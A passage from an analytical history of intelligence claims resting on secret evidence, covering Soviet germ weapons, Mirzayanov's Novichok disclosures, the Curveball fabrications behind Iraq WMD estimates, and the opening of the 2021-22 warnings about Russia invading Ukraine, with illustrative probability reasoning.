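American officials did not publicise their strong finding from Pasechnik, although they had hurried to announce a weak one in the yellow rain affair. The Berlin Wall fell within about two weeks of Pasechnik's defection. When President George Bush met Gorbachev at Malta in early December, he did not raise the germ-weapons programme, and they had much else to discuss, including the future of Germany. A former official in the Bush administration later told Alibek that American and British leaders believed private pressure would work and feared that a public quarrel would endanger other arms-control agreements and weaken Gorbachev.

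Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which senior American and British figures pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze to close the programme. Davis, who supported the quiet approach, says the West wanted to assure Moscow that it would not be publicly condemned if it told the truth. The approach didn't work. Alibek thinks the silence gave Biopreparat unexpected extra time and that research on new weapons went on for two more years. It is hard to say whether publicity would have stopped the research sooner, because Gorbachev had little control over his generals by then.

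Defence intelligence staffs, whose warnings critics had mocked for a decade, would have gained from publicity, but the politicians they answered to wanted to avoid it. That makes the charge more believable, since governments with good reasons to keep quiet are unlikely to have pressed it so often on thin evidence. It also means that outsiders could learn almost nothing from the silence. Suppose an outsider in 1990 thought there was a 20% chance that a huge Soviet programme existed, and that Western governments would have announced the programme 20% of the time if it existed and 5% of the time if it did not. Hearing no announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 80/95, or 0.84, and lowers the outsider's estimate only to about 17%.

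The secrecy continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Spectator (1993) noted in January that Pasechnik's name had never before appeared in the British press. Alibek's stayed out of the news for longer, whereas Vil Mirzayanov, a Russian chemist who also knew secrets, went to the newspapers. In September 1992 Russia signed a joint statement with Britain and the United States that promised access to its military germ laboratories, but it never opened them. A British minister later told Parliament that five sites had been visited since the statement, all of them non-military (Hansard, 1994). In 1999 another minister said there had been four. He declined to name them, citing the terms of the agreement and the government's code on access to information, according to Hansard.

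### The American programme that did not exist

Soviet scientists had also heard a threat claim based on secret evidence. Everyone Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed from the secret laboratories had attended KGB briefings claiming that the United States was still developing germ weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some thought this was crude propaganda, but Alibek believed it until he saw the abandoned American sites. The claim was false, because President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in November 1969.

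American agencies had helped to spread the same falsehood. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence misleading information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing this work. According to Leitenberg, the National Security Council and the CIA did not know about the operation until early 1971. It ended by the middle of the year, before either country had signed the treaty but at about the time Soviet leaders were deciding to expand their own programme.

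Leitenberg calls the American operation "incomprehensibly foolish", but he thinks it did not persuade Moscow to undertake the largest germ-weapons programme in history. It does not appear in the Central Committee papers, and his interviews with Politburo staff, diplomats and senior weapons scientists convinced him that it made no difference to the decision. The papers are weak evidence because they date from 1986 to 1992, and Soviet leaders had made the decision some fifteen years earlier. The interviews are stronger evidence, though few people had been close to that decision and the programme's secrecy kept most later officials from learning about it.

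Zilinskas gives reasons to think Moscow would have distrusted Nixon anyway. Soviet military intelligence routinely exaggerated American strength, and Soviet generals tended to copy any new technology the Americans were developing. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured the former American germ-weapons laboratories, which were becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial. A double agent's message would have confirmed what Soviet officials already believed. Leitenberg adds that Soviet intelligence never identified where in the United States the secret work was going on.

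## Mirzayanov and the Novichok nerve agents, 1992 to 2018

Unlike Pasechnik and Alibek, Vil Mirzayanov took his secrets to a Moscow newspaper. They concerned nerve agents, poisons that disrupt signals between nerves and muscles. On 20 September 1992, he and a fellow chemist, Lev Fedorov, wrote in Moscow News that a secret institute in the capital had developed a nerve agent deadlier than any other known, and that the military had tested it earlier that year. Diplomats in Geneva, including Russians, had just agreed on the text of a treaty banning chemical weapons. The public saw no physical proof that such an agent existed until 2018, when someone used one in the English city of Salisbury.

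### A chemist who looked for leaks

A US government translation service, JPRS (1992), collected much of what Mirzayanov told the Russian press and published it in English. He had spent more than 25 years at the State Union Scientific Research Institute of Organic Chemistry and Technology, which developed new poisons and ways to manufacture them. He specialised in measuring tiny traces of them in air, water and soil, and had helped with field trials and with starting up production. For his last five years he ran the department that guarded the institute against foreign technical spying. Both jobs gave him direct access to secret information, because he could hardly test waste water for a secret poison without knowing what it was, or hide the programme from spies without knowing what they might find.

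Outsiders can seldom validate a source like Mirzayanov, but the institute's director, Viktor Petrunin, confirmed in a Pravda article of January 1993, translated by JPRS (1993), that Mirzayanov had run the counter-espionage department and analysed samples. Petrunin was trying to discredit him. He blamed the revelations on a grudge over losing the post, and quoted Mirzayanov's own reports that the site was clean, including one from 1986 based on 1,351 samples. Mirzayanov was now telling Muscovites that the institute had polluted its surroundings, so either he had signed false reports or he was exaggerating.

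That weakens his claims about pollution more than his claims about the weapon. Petrunin never quite denied the weapon, saying only that the institute "today" did no work connected with producing chemical arms. He also had a stake, since Fedorov named him as one of three men who received a secret Lenin Prize in 1991 for getting the new agent into production.

Fedorov could not corroborate Mirzayanov's account of the new agent, because he worked for the Academy of Sciences, had no access to secret material, and could only repeat what Mirzayanov told him about it.

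In a magazine interview just before his arrest, Mirzayanov added that a plant in Volgograd had made between five and ten tonnes of the agent, and that field trials near the city of Nukus in Uzbekistan had ended that spring. He also described a binary version, in which two components mix on the way to the target to form the poison. He could have learned all this through his work. His claim that Russia's total stock of chemical weapons was 60,000 to 70,000 tonnes, against an official 40,000, had weaker support because he was repeating what specialists at the institute had said.

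The accusation that mattered most abroad concerned the new Chemical Weapons Convention. Fedorov said that Russia could keep the binary weapon without technically breaking the treaty, because the weapon's components were missing from the draft list of substances open to inspection. He was wrong about the law, since the treaty bans any toxic chemical that a state makes for use as a weapon, listed or not. But he had found a real gap in verification, because routine declarations and inspections depend on the lists.

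Russian officials replied, with some justification, that no agreement in force yet banned developing or producing chemical weapons. A 1990 deal with the United States to stop production was still unratified. But Mikhail Gorbachev had announced in 1987 that production had stopped, so a later batch would have broken a public promise. Senator Moynihan (1994), in *Russia's Secret Nerve Gas*, called the case "particularly disturbing" because negotiators had reached agreement in Geneva less than two weeks before the article appeared.

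### The arrest as evidence

The Baltimore Sun reported the new agent on 16 September 1992. The Defence Ministry first responded two days later, when an unnamed senior official dismissed the story as an irresponsible fabrication, according to another collection from JPRS (1992). On 22 October security officers took Mirzayanov's front door off its hinges and arrested him for disclosing state secrets.

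Only true information can be leaked, and the newspaper Trud concluded within a week that the article must contain true facts. A senior prosecutor came close to agreeing when he told Izvestia that the facts Mirzayanov had published were indisputably on the list of state secrets, though he would not say which. On 30 October General Anatoly Kuntsevich, who ran the president's committee on chemical disarmament and was another of the alleged prize-winners, argued that no agreement prohibited research and testing, which suggests that the programme existed.

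Mirzayanov's arrest did not by itself prove that the weapon he described existed, because Russian secrecy rules covered far more than weapons. His wife told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that even saying where he worked counted as revealing a state secret. Izvestia heard unofficially that his offence was naming the site of the secret work. He might therefore have been arrested for naming a real institute even if he had invented the weapon.

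Suppose, for illustration, that a reader of Moscow News gave the story a 50% chance of being true. If the agent existed, the chance of a secrecy prosecution was perhaps 50%. If it did not exist, the chance might be 10%, since prosecutors rarely charge people with leaking something made up. The likelihood ratio is then 5, and the prosecution raises the reader's belief to 83%. But if naming the institute could itself lead to prosecution, and the chance was therefore 30% even without a real agent, the ratio falls to about 1.7 and belief rises only to 63%.

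Mirzayanov had published much the same claim in the newspaper Kuranty in October 1991 without being arrested, so something besides the secret itself must have prompted his arrest a year later. It may have been a second Baltimore Sun article, of 18 October 1992, which gave the programme's code name, Foliant, and the weapon's, Novichok, or "newcomer". An official signed the arrest order two days after it appeared. The Moscow Times' *Scientists Arrested for Article* reported another theory, that the exposure had embarrassed the government after President Boris Yeltsin's assurance in January that Russia was complying with an arms control agreement. Even a false story could have embarrassed the government if foreigners believed it.

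Chemical weapons were not on the secrets list when officers arrested Mirzayanov, according to an article by the writer David Wise that Moynihan put into the Congressional Record. *Post-Soviet Sakharovs* (Waller, 2016) notes that Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin added them retroactively in March 1993, in a decree that was itself secret. If Wise is right, the prosecutor's remark about the list was weaker evidence than it seemed. The decree may be better evidence than the arrest, because prosecutors who needed chemical weapons on the list were no longer just punishing a man for naming his workplace.

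Mirzayanov's trial began in closed court in January 1994, and he went back to jail for refusing to take part. The US ambassador, Thomas Pickering, said it seemed strange to prosecute someone "for telling the truth" about an activity contrary to a treaty obligation, the closest Washington came at the time to confirming the story. On 11 March the chief prosecutor dropped all charges. Englund, the Baltimore Sun reporter, recalls that the United States and Germany were pressing Moscow, which badly wanted an excuse to end the prosecution. It got one when the interpreter at Englund's interrogation said the official transcript was inaccurate. The case collapsed because of pressure and procedure, so its collapse is hardly evidence against what Mirzayanov had written.

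### Other insiders and a German sample

Vladimir Uglev, one of Russia's top binary-weapons scientists according to Waller's *The chemical weapons coverup*, also spoke to the Russian press in 1993. He had helped develop the agents, so he could vouch from his own work for things that Mirzayanov had mainly measured. Waller writes that the authorities persecuted Mirzayanov but never disputed his account. He overlooks the Defence Ministry's denial, though officials did put more effort into punishing Mirzayanov than into rebutting him.

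Western governments may have received better corroboration within a few years, but the public did not hear of it until May 2018. Four German media organisations then reported that the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, had obtained a sample of Novichok from a Russian scientist in the 1990s. According to The Local, he had asked for safety for himself and his family in exchange. According to a summary of the report in The Japan Times (2018), a Swedish laboratory analysed the sample, the German government and military received the formula, and Western countries used the information to develop countermeasures.

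A sample would have been strong evidence, despite the weaknesses of samples that yellow rain had exposed, but the public got only a news story about one. The journalists relied on unnamed people involved in the operation, and the BND refused to comment, according to Fox News' *Germany obtained sample of Novichok in the 1990s*. The story was therefore another claim based on secret evidence, and it came too late to help those who had been trying to judge whether Mirzayanov was telling the truth.

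If the German report is right, several governments knew for some twenty years that Mirzayanov had been telling the truth about the agent, and did not say so. They had some decent reasons for keeping quiet. Publicity could have exposed the scientist who supplied the sample, and it would have revealed to Moscow what Western detectors could now find. Germany also faced a legal dilemma when it was offered a sample, because treaties forbade it to make such weapons.

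There were also political reasons for secrecy. Mirzayanov suspected in 1992 that the Bush administration did not want to admit, just before an election, that the Russians had deceived it. The Clinton administration later wanted the Senate to ratify the treaty, and evidence of Russian cheating could have made that harder. Waller, a hostile critic of the Clinton administration, points to a leaked Pentagon report on the new agents that officials had classified only as "secret". He argues that they would have chosen "top secret" to protect sources, so they must have been hiding inconvenient facts. This is suggestive, but officials could also have kept the classification low by leaving sensitive material out of the report.

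### Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military officer who had spied for Britain, fell unconscious on a bench in Salisbury with his daughter Yulia. Nick Bailey, a police officer who attended, also went to hospital. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok agent and said it was "highly likely" that Russia was responsible. It then asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, to check its identification of the poison.

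The inspectors took the precautions that the yellow rain investigators had neglected. According to OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), they checked the three patients against official photo identification, collected their blood, and took their own samples from places that might still be contaminated. They kept a full chain of custody. They also took portions of the British samples to verify the British analysis. Four laboratories tested the material, and no member government took part in the technical work, according to OPCW's *Salisbury incident*. The results confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, which was almost free of impurities.

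The inspectors named the chemical only in a classified report to member governments. They did not say who had made or used it. Boris Johnson, the British foreign secretary, presented the results as proof of Britain's case, Courthouse News reported, but they confirmed only Britain's identification of the chemical. Its purity suggests that skilled chemists made it in a good laboratory, but does not show which country they worked for. The German story also makes the chemical weaker evidence against Moscow in particular, because it means that several Western states had known the formula since the 1990s. Britain needed other evidence to blame Russia, and in September 2018 it charged two Russians it identified as military intelligence officers. Russia denied any involvement.

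On 30 June two more people fell ill in nearby Amesbury, and one died. The inspectors found the same chemical there. In 2020 Germany announced that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with a Novichok agent, and laboratories in France and Sweden confirmed the finding, DW reported.

These tests vindicate the core of Mirzayanov's claim, that a new group of nerve agents existed, but a laboratory in 2018 could not establish what Volgograd had produced in 1991. No open evidence has confirmed his figure of five to ten tonnes.

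Russia returned to denial in the spring of 2018, when its Foreign Ministry stated several times that Novichok did not exist. Proekt, a Russian investigative outlet, compared those statements with the secrecy trial. The comparison is fair, but Mirzayanov had not named the substance in Moscow News, as Green Left's *Secret trial of Russian scientist* pointed out, so denying only the name would not necessarily contradict the trial. A presidential envoy, for instance, said only that Shikhany, the main chemical test site, had never stored chemical weapons by that name. But according to NDTV's *Russian Defector Gave Novichok Sample To Germany In 90s* (2018), Moscow also claimed that it had never had any programme to develop such agents, which is much harder to reconcile with the trial.

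In November 2019 the treaty's members agreed to add Novichok agents to the list of the most tightly controlled chemicals, their first change to the treaty's lists. The decision closed much of the gap that Fedorov had described 27 years earlier. Russia had put forward one of the two proposals and joined the consensus, though a state can support a ban on a weapon without admitting that it ever made one.

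### The structures in the book

Mirzayanov had withheld the formulae in 1992. After the trial he moved to the United States, and in 2008 he published a memoir, *State Secrets*, that included the agents' chemical structures. He wanted governments to add the agents to the control lists, which required identifying them. Critics could object that he was also informing terrorists and hostile states, since a would-be maker could learn from a structure what to make, though not how to make it. Publication also had a political drawback, because in 2018 Russian officials could argue that many countries could have made the Salisbury poison, since the formula was in a book anyone could buy.

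At first, the book did little to settle whether he was right. A drawing of a molecule does not show that a Soviet plant ever made it, and in 2013 the OPCW's scientific advisers still said they had too little information to comment on whether Novichok agents existed. Governments that knew more were reluctant to help. In 2009 the State Department told American delegates to avoid discussing the book, according to a diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks later published.

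Mirzayanov could have given the structures to the OPCW more safely in confidence. But the OPCW answers to its member governments, including those that did not want to discuss the subject, and his more discreet article of 1992 had reportedly caused little excitement among Western chemical-weapons experts. The case for publishing is weaker because the book did not lead directly to the new controls, which came eleven years later, after the poisonings in England. Governments then had to describe the agents openly themselves to add them to the treaty's public lists.

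## Curveball and Iraq's mobile germ laboratories, 2000 to 2004

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, the Iraqi engineer whom American intelligence called Curveball, told German intelligence officers that he had worked on germ-weapons factories mounted on trucks. He had no confirmation from an employer of where he had worked or what he had done there, whereas Mirzayanov's employer had confirmed both in print. In October 2002 the US agencies relied mainly on him when they declared with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated his story to the UN Security Council in February 2003. He had invented the story, and the CIA did not interview him until a year after the invasion that the story had helped to justify.

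President George W. Bush appointed the Silberman-Robb Commission in 2004 to explain why the intelligence agencies had been wrong. Its *Case Study* of Iraq and the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) give outsiders an unusually full view of one secret source, though censors blacked out much of the Senate report.

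### Almost a hundred reports and no interview

Curveball reached Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum, as Prados (2007), in *The Record on Curveball*, recounts. His story then travelled to Washington in stages:

1. Germany's BND questioned him. He spoke in English and Arabic, and the BND wrote up his answers in German.
2. The Defense HUMINT Service, a Pentagon office that collects intelligence from human sources, translated the reports back into English. It sent out almost 100 of them between January 2000 and September 2001.
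3. Analysts at several agencies decided whether to believe them. WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons intelligence, took the lead.
4. The analysts' judgments went into briefings for senior officials and finally into the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002.

The Germans would not let Americans question him. They explained that he refused to talk to Americans and spoke no English.

Two rounds of translation caused some misunderstandings, but a worse weakness was that no American agency had validated the source. Defense HUMINT considered itself merely a "conduit", and one of its officials told the Silberman-Robb Commission that analysts validated a source by finding the information credible. But analysts could tell from the reports only whether the story was consistent and technically possible, not whether Curveball had held the job he claimed or what he hoped to gain. The commission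 pointed out that the CIA routinely investigates even sources it cannot meet, so the German refusal was only a partial excuse.

According to Curveball, Iraq had built seven mobile production units to hide its work from UN inspectors. He said that one had started production by 1997 and that he had been present in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers. The technical detail impressed WINPAC's analysts. Satellite images showed buildings where he said they were, and in the mid-1990s UN inspectors had found Iraqi notes that mentioned mobile fermentation. The story also fitted an existing theory. A State Department analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that American specialists already believed germ-weapons programmes were moving from large factories to small mobile ones, and called this "a built-in bias".

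An engineer who knew Iraq could have described real buildings and workable fermenters whether or not anyone had made germs there. Margaret Henoch, a CIA operations manager, argued that the images proved only that Curveball had been to the places he described, and she suspected that he had taken some details from public sources. *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, Leading to War's compilation of prewar statements, quotes a participant's account of a meeting at which an analyst said she had confirmed many of Curveball's details on the internet. The CIA's operations chief for Germany shouted that he had got them there too.

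The satellite images were a much better test of Curveball's account, and they contradicted it. At Djerf al-Naddaf, a site he called central to the programme, a six-foot wall blocked the route he said the trailers used. Two foreign services pointed this out in 2001. The analysts set aside the evidence of the wall because it did not fit the rest of his account, and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool satellites.

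Suppose, for illustration, that the analysts were 80% sure Curveball was telling the truth before they saw the wall. If he was, there was perhaps a 5% chance that the images would show a wall there, real or fake. If he was inventing the trailers, the chance was perhaps 30%. The wall was therefore six times as likely if he was inventing them, so the analysts' confidence in him should have fallen from 80% to 40%. The possibility that the wall was a decoy could not justify leaving their confidence unchanged.

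### From "suggests" to "has"

The agencies' language became steadily more certain.

| Date | Who | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Joint assessment by the agencies | "credible reporting from a single source suggests" production, but "we cannot confirm" it |
| October 2001 | WINPAC | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three germ agents |
| September 2002 | George Tenet, CIA director, to senators | "we know" that Iraq can make germ agents in mobile units |
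| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate | Iraq "has" biological weapons |

Certainty about Iraq's mobile germ laboratories grew far more than the evidence for them. Curveball's reports stopped in September 2001, and the few other sources on mobile units added little. The Los Angeles Times found that the Bush administration's warnings about Iraqi germ weapons grew more dire even though Curveball's information had not changed in two years.

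Rushed editing was partly to blame. In May 2002 the White House asked for an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons, and officials began writing it before there was a classified estimate to summarise. In September Senator Richard Durbin requested the estimate within three weeks, though such work normally takes months. While trying to make the two documents agree, officials dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the estimate's key judgments, the summary that busy readers rely on. The flat statement that Baghdad had biological weapons appeared only in that summary. A CIA analyst later told Senate staff that the caveat should have stayed in. The Silberman-Robb Commission concluded that the short deadline did not substantially change the judgments, though it evidently made them sound more certain.

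The estimate also described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies considered "credible". The analysts apparently meant that his story was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would conclude that he was reliable. The Admiralty code rates plausibility and reliability separately to prevent this confusion. Curveball should have been rated F for reliability, meaning there was no basis for judging it, because no American had established who he was.

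Other parts of the estimate had similar faults. Its key judgments gave an even chance that smallpox was part of Iraq's weapons programme. The main text added that "credible evidence is limited", but officials left this out of the key judgments, partly to save space. The CIA later told the Senate Intelligence Committee that it had no evidence Iraq had ever turned smallpox into a weapon. People may say "fifty-fifty" when they have almost no evidence, so readers could mistake the even chance for a finding.

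The estimate also expressed concern that Iraq was rebuilding a plant that had once made vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease. It did not mention that Iraq had recently had an outbreak of the disease and may well have needed the vaccine. Curveball also influenced assessments of subjects he had never claimed to know about. *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes an analyst as saying that much of the confidence about chemical weapons rested on the confidence about biological ones.

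### One witness counted as four

The estimate attributed its judgment about mobile factories to "multiple" sources. There were four, but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and the other three had supplied one each on the subject.

The first of the three was another asylum seeker, who said in June 2001 that Iraq was making germ weapons in transportable units at an armaments factory. Satellite images showed no such units there, and the analysts assumed that Iraq had hidden them. The asylum seeker took back his statement in October 2003. Defense HUMINT never explained why and never recalled or corrected his original report.

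The second was an Iraqi major introduced by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. His American interviewer thought that someone had coached him and that he had embellished much of his account, but the report sent to analysts described him as reliable. In May 2002 Defense HUMINT issued a notice that he was a fabricator. It did not recall his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the warning and recognise the report as his. By July they were using the report again, and it went into the October estimate. He had described mobile research laboratories, whereas Curveball described factories, so his account would have been poor support for Curveball's even if it had been true.

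The last source reported fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. Much of what the Senate committee wrote about him is still redacted, so outsiders cannot judge how reliable he was. But his agreement with Curveball on the general idea of mobile laboratories was weak corroboration, because UN inspectors had been looking for them for years and the idea was no secret.

Mistaking one source for four could greatly increase a reader's confidence. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance that Iraq had mobile factories should raise that to 95% after reports from four independent sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. One such source would raise it only to 43%, and a ratio of 3 is generous for a man nobody had checked. Repetition may have had a similar effect on the president. The Silberman-Robb Commission warned that daily briefings on one topic seem to offer fresh confirmation, even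 when every item comes from the same person.

In December 2002 an aide to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, listed reasons to trust Curveball. One was that American contractors had confirmed or replicated his design, and the aide added "(it works)". A working replica would have been useful physical evidence that the design was possible, though not that Iraq had built it. Leitenberg (2006), in *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity*, looked for the replica and found only drawings. Graphic artists at Battelle, a research contractor, had apparently drawn them from a list of equipment that the CIA and Battelle thought such vehicles would need. Nobody seems to have built a mock-up or grown even a harmless test organism.

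If Leitenberg is right, the CIA cited its own assumptions as confirmation of Curveball's story. He found that another contractor had been building a mock germ truck since September 2001, almost certainly to train American special forces. He could not rule out that CIA officials took some reassurance from the mock truck too.

### Warnings that did not reach Powell

Officials inside the CIA raised doubts about Curveball for almost three years before the war.

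| Date | Warning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | A Pentagon official on loan to the CIA met Curveball, who had a hangover and spoke excellent English | The official told CIA colleagues informally |
| Early 2001 | The Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him | CIA analysts learned of this, but those at other agencies did not |
| April 2002 | Another foreign service thought some of his behaviour typical of fabricators | It still believed much of his account, and so did the analysts |
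| Autumn 2002 | Tyler Drumheller, the CIA's head of European operations, said a German official had called Curveball "crazy" and a possible fabricator | Drumheller said he told three CIA offices |
| 19 December 2002 | Henoch argued that nobody should rely on him | WINPAC's analyst disagreed and prevailed |
| 27 January 2003 | The CIA's Berlin station warned that nobody could verify his information | He remained in Powell's speech |
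| 4 February 2003 | The official who had met him in 2000 put his concerns in an e-mail | A superior decided they were nothing new |

Many of these warnings concerned Curveball's conduct, such as his drinking, and could be true even if he had worked in a weapons factory. People who believed him could therefore dismiss the warnings without re-examining his story. The discovery that he spoke English was more important, because it undermined one of the Germans' stated reasons for keeping Americans away from him.

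The aide who called the December meeting regarded WINPAC's analyst as the "master of the case" and looked to her for answers. She knew the reports best, but, as Prados notes, WINPAC had already used them in the October estimate and so had a stake in their being true. Henoch took her doubts to James Pavitt, the head of CIA operations, and recalled him telling her that such judgments belonged to analysts. Pavitt did not remember the meeting but said he would have agreed with that view. The operations officers therefore left the judgment of Curveball's reliability to the analysts, who could assess only what he had reported.

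People also expressed their doubts more mildly in writing. Henoch recalled telling the December meeting that Curveball was unreliable, but in her e-mail before the meeting she conceded that he had "some access" and suggested that he had been "embellishing, a bit". She also wrote that he had been more helpful while he needed resettlement than afterwards, which was a stronger reason for doubt.

Drumheller at first thought the German warning was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence. Pavitt also said he had not known how much depended on Curveball. The estimate had exaggerated the number of sources, which reassured the people who knew its main source was weak.

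Drumheller said he warned McLaughlin in person and Tenet by telephone the night before Powell's speech, but both denied it. Tenet also wrote that the German official later denied using the word "fabricator" and said he had warned only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify. Even that milder warning should have kept the words "high confidence" out of the estimate. The Silberman-Robb Commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts of some kind, but less sure how much detail he had received. It found no evidence that anyone had passed the doubts to Powell.

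### The trailers

In April and May 2003 American and allied forces found two suspicious trailers in Iraq. Interviewers showed photographs to Curveball, who said that some components resembled those he had described. On 28 May the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) published a report presenting the trailers as germ factories. According to Leitenberg, the DIA had received a draft report the day before from its own technical team, which had found that the trailers were for making hydrogen. Curveball's recognition of the parts was not independent evidence, because the trailers were supposed to confirm his own story.

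The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the invasion, agreed about the hydrogen. It found no evidence that Iraq had possessed or was developing mobile germ factories, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. Iraq still had trained scientists and some equipment it could have used to start again, but this was far short of the programme described in the estimate, so the core of the claim was inflated.

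Curveball's account of his own past lost credibility once investigators could speak to people who knew him. His supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the project began. The supposed designers of the trucks had never heard of him. Travel records showed he was out of Iraq at the time of the fatal accident he said he had witnessed in 1998. By October 2003 WINPAC analysts working in Iraq had told the head of the Iraq Survey Group that Curveball's reporting was "all false".

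The CIA took another seven months to withdraw Curveball's reporting. The Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst who argued that Curveball had lied had to leave his office after his director accused him of "making waves". The CIA's inspector general instead attributed the delay to managers, who wanted to let the search in Iraq finish and were still trying to interview Curveball. The Germans agreed to an interview in March 2004. CIA officers asked Curveball about the wall at Djerf al-Naddaf, and he could not explain it. In May the CIA and Defense HUMINT recalled all his reports.

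In a Guardian interview republished by Common Dreams (2011), Curveball admitted that he had made everything up and said he had wanted to help remove Saddam Hussein. The CIA had suspected that he wanted asylum. That motive better explains why he became less helpful after the Germans let him stay, though he may have had both. CIA investigators found no sign that the Iraqi National Congress had coached him.

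Curveball also said that the BND had once confronted him with a denial from his former boss, according to DefenceTalk's *Defector admits fabricating crucial Iraq WMD intel report*. He said he backed down, but that the Germans continued to take him seriously. This account shifts some of the blame from him to the Germans, so it needs support from another source. If it is true, one conversation with an outside witness had already exposed him before the war.

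### The lesson of 1991

The agencies had underestimated Iraq's germ weapons programme once before. Ahead of the 1991 Gulf War, they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of germ agent. After Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected in 1995, Iraq admitted making more than 30,000 litres and filling 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with it.

The Silberman-Robb Commission considered it reasonable for analysts to suspect that Iraq still had such weapons. Saddam had lied to inspectors for years, and other countries' services had the same suspicion. But the commission criticized analysts for treating the hypothesis as fact after it had "hardened into a presumption". They began to demand proof that Iraq had no weapons, and treated contrary evidence as further Iraqi deception. A CIA memo conceded that inspectors had never found the mobile factories, but took their "years of fruitless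 searches" as a sign that the factories were well hidden. Team B had reasoned in the same way about the Soviet submarine detector.

Iraq's record gave the analysts good reason to start with a high estimate, but they in effect used it again to dismiss evidence that should have lowered that estimate. An agency that has missed a secret programme should allow for a wider range of possibilities, including that its target has since given the programme up.

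Analysts' fear of another mistake was still understandable. American troops were likely to invade, and an analyst who wrongly dismissed germ weapons might leave them without protection. Assuming the worst was sensible for deciding how many gas masks to send, but it was a bad basis for telling Congress what weapons Iraq had.

### Whether politics shaped the estimate

The Silberman-Robb Commission found that no analyst had changed a judgment in response to political pressure. Every analyst it interviewed denied doing so, and the CIA's ombudsman for politicisation had reached the same conclusion after confidential interviews. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee also found no evidence that officials had tried to make analysts change their minds, though three Democratic senators disagreed.

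The timing partly supports the commission. Analysts accepted Curveball's story and raised their estimate of the threat in 2000, before Bush took office, so his administration's wish for war cannot explain why they first believed it. The analysts' denials that they bent their judgment for superiors are weaker evidence, because people seldom admit to doing this and may not notice when they do.

The commission itself described an atmosphere that discouraged doubt. WINPAC analysts said managers rewarded work that supported the accepted view of Iraq and discouraged work that did not. Such complaints extended beyond Iraq. In a 2004 survey, 17% of WINPAC's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it hard to publish opposing ones, compared with 23% across the CIA's analytical branch. An Energy Department analyst denied that there had been any pressure but conceded that his department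 "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme.

The expectation of war could keep officials from passing on a warning, even without an order. When the official who had met Curveball objected to Powell's draft, a CIA superior replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said". The superior added that, in the interest of truth, they owed somebody a sentence or two of warning. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector’s Unreliability* found no evidence that anyone gave it. The superior told Senate staff that nobody had pressed him and that he knew war was coming from reading the Washington Post. That may be true, but he had still decided that Curveball's honesty no longer affected whether the war would happen.

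Critics who saw politicisation were often asking how the president and his colleagues had used the intelligence. Bush had limited the commission to the work of the agencies, and it acknowledged that it was "not authorized to investigate" how policymakers had used their assessments. Media Matters (2006) pointed this out when a columnist claimed that the commission had cleared Bush of lying. The commission's finding therefore covers whether judgments were bent inside the agencies and leaves open whether politicians exaggerated them in public.

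The Arms Control Association notes that before the intelligence agencies had finished their formal joint estimate, Vice President Dick Cheney declared that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. It also notes that Congress, not the White House, had requested the estimate. Cheney may have relied on earlier briefings, some of which already used Curveball's reports. But the administration had made its public case without waiting for the estimate, so a more cautious one might not have changed its policy.

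## The warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine, 2021 to 2022

On 17 February 2022, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the UN Security Council that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. His warning relied on secret intelligence, as Colin Powell's speech on Iraq had when he was secretary of state 19 years earlier. Blinken acknowledged that some people doubted the warning, "recalling previous instances where intelligence ultimately did not bear out". Russia invaded a week later, vindicating the core of what the United States and Britain had been saying since November 2021. Mirzayanov, by contrast, had waited 26 years for physical proof.

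### What Washington and London published

American analysts first worried about Russian troops near Ukraine in April 2021, but their alarm faded when Moscow said it would send the troops back to base. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a study published by the US Army War College, dates the serious warning to October, when President Joe Biden's advisers showed him evidence of a planned attack on several fronts.

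US officials were cautious in public at first. On 3 November General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, said that an invasion was not imminent. A month later officials gave the Washington Post a declassified map from ODNI, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies. *Potential for 175,000 Russian Forces Near Ukraine* (2021) put about 70,000 Russian troops near the border and in Crimea, and projected up to 175,000. WITF's *US intelligence finds Russia planning Ukraine offensive* (2021) reported that American officials believed Moscow was planning a "possible" offensive that could begin as soon as early 2022.

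More specific claims followed.

| Date | Public claim | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December | Russia may gather 175,000 troops and attack in early 2022 | British and Estonian figures reached 140,000 to 150,000 by February, and Russia invaded on the 24th |
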